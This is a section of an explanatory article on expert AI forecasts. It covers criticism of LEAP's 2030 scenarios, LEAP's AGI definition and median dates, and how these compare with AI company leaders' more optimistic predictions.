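### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

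LEAP's researchers have tried to fix the human comparison by describing it in more detail. In 2025 they gave the panel three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030 ("slow", "moderate" and "rapid" progress) and asked which would best match what actually happens. All three used human professionals of 2025 as the standard for reliability and cost. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and make songs as good as a major record label's. Household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes.

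Critics objected that this was an odd description of slow progress, that it left no scenario for people who expected less, and that the label may have encouraged respondents to treat large advances as the minimum. Metaculus users, who are usually optimistic about AI, didn't expect such household robots until mid-2032. One of LEAP's researchers replied that respondents only had to choose the best match, so the slow scenario also covered any slower future. Some panelists had even thought the slow scenario had already happened. This supports the reply, but it also means that people who gave the same answer had very different ideas of what they were predicting.

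A more technical objection was that LEAP had asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, but presented the average answers as probabilities, such as a 23% chance of rapid progress. A forecaster might answer 30% because they are sure that 30% of the panel will choose a scenario, or because they see a 30% chance that the whole panel will choose it. The institute accepted the criticism, and in December 2025 it changed the report to say that the average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario.

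### AGI with a fixed human standard

In spring 2026 LEAP asked its panelists directly about AGI. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th percentile of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of that occupation's economically useful non-physical tasks. The system is compared with professionals' performance in 2025, and it may cost at most five times as much to run as equivalent human labor. Panelists gave the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, which avoids confusing votes with probabilities.

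Fixing the year matters because people will increasingly work with AI, so a standard based on the best professionals of 2040 would rise with every tool they adopted. The cost limit excludes systems that are far more expensive than a person, but it is looser than HLMI's requirement that machines be cheaper than people. If an employee costs $100 an hour, the machine may cost up to $500 for the same work under LEAP's limit. LEAP's skill standard is stricter than HLMI's, because the 90th percentile is well above an ordinary worker. Because LEAP's standard covers "every occupation", the result also depends on the office job that is hardest for AI.

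The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI in this sense before 2100. If it arrives by then, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median of 2047. People who quote 2050 often leave out the condition. The experts' overall chance of AGI reaches 50% at roughly 2057, when the conditional chance is 62.5% (0.5 / 0.8), interpolating linearly between 2050 and 2065. This is only approximate because it treats the group's medians as one person's forecast.

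The Forecasting Research Institute also defines its target in two ways. A footnote to its summary defines AGI as a system that outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Beating the best person in a field is much harder than reaching the 90th percentile, as the longer definition requires, but doing so on "the vast majority" of tasks overall is a looser requirement than covering 90% of tasks in every occupation. The panel presumably answered the longer version, but a reader who sees only the footnote would interpret the 2050 forecast differently.

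Leaders of AI companies expect AGI much sooner. In early 2026 Hassabis said it could arrive in five years, about two decades before LEAP's median. Part of this gap comes from different definitions. LEAP's requires a commercial product that beats nine out of ten professionals in every office occupation at a limited price, which Hassabis was not predicting. But definitions can't easily explain the whole gap, because the Metaculus date for general AI is November 2030 even though its definition requires robotic abilities, which LEAP's leaves out.

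Such leaders have a mixed record. The predictions that AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks as missed include Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code that year, and one by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that AI agents would join the workforce. The site selects the most prominent predictions and had settled only five by September 2026, so its success rate of one in five is weak evidence. Todd compared a wider range of forecasts and found that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Developments they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

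Experts and superforecasters have instead underestimated progress. When Todd joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, he predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel expected. By September 2026, the best score was already 94%. Nobody has tested whether Todd's rule for company leaders holds for longer forecasts. If it does, Hassabis's forecast of AGI in five years would become five to 15 years, or between 2031 and 2041. LEAP's experts put the chance of AGI by 2039 at only about 20%, after allowing for the possibility that it doesn't arrive this century.
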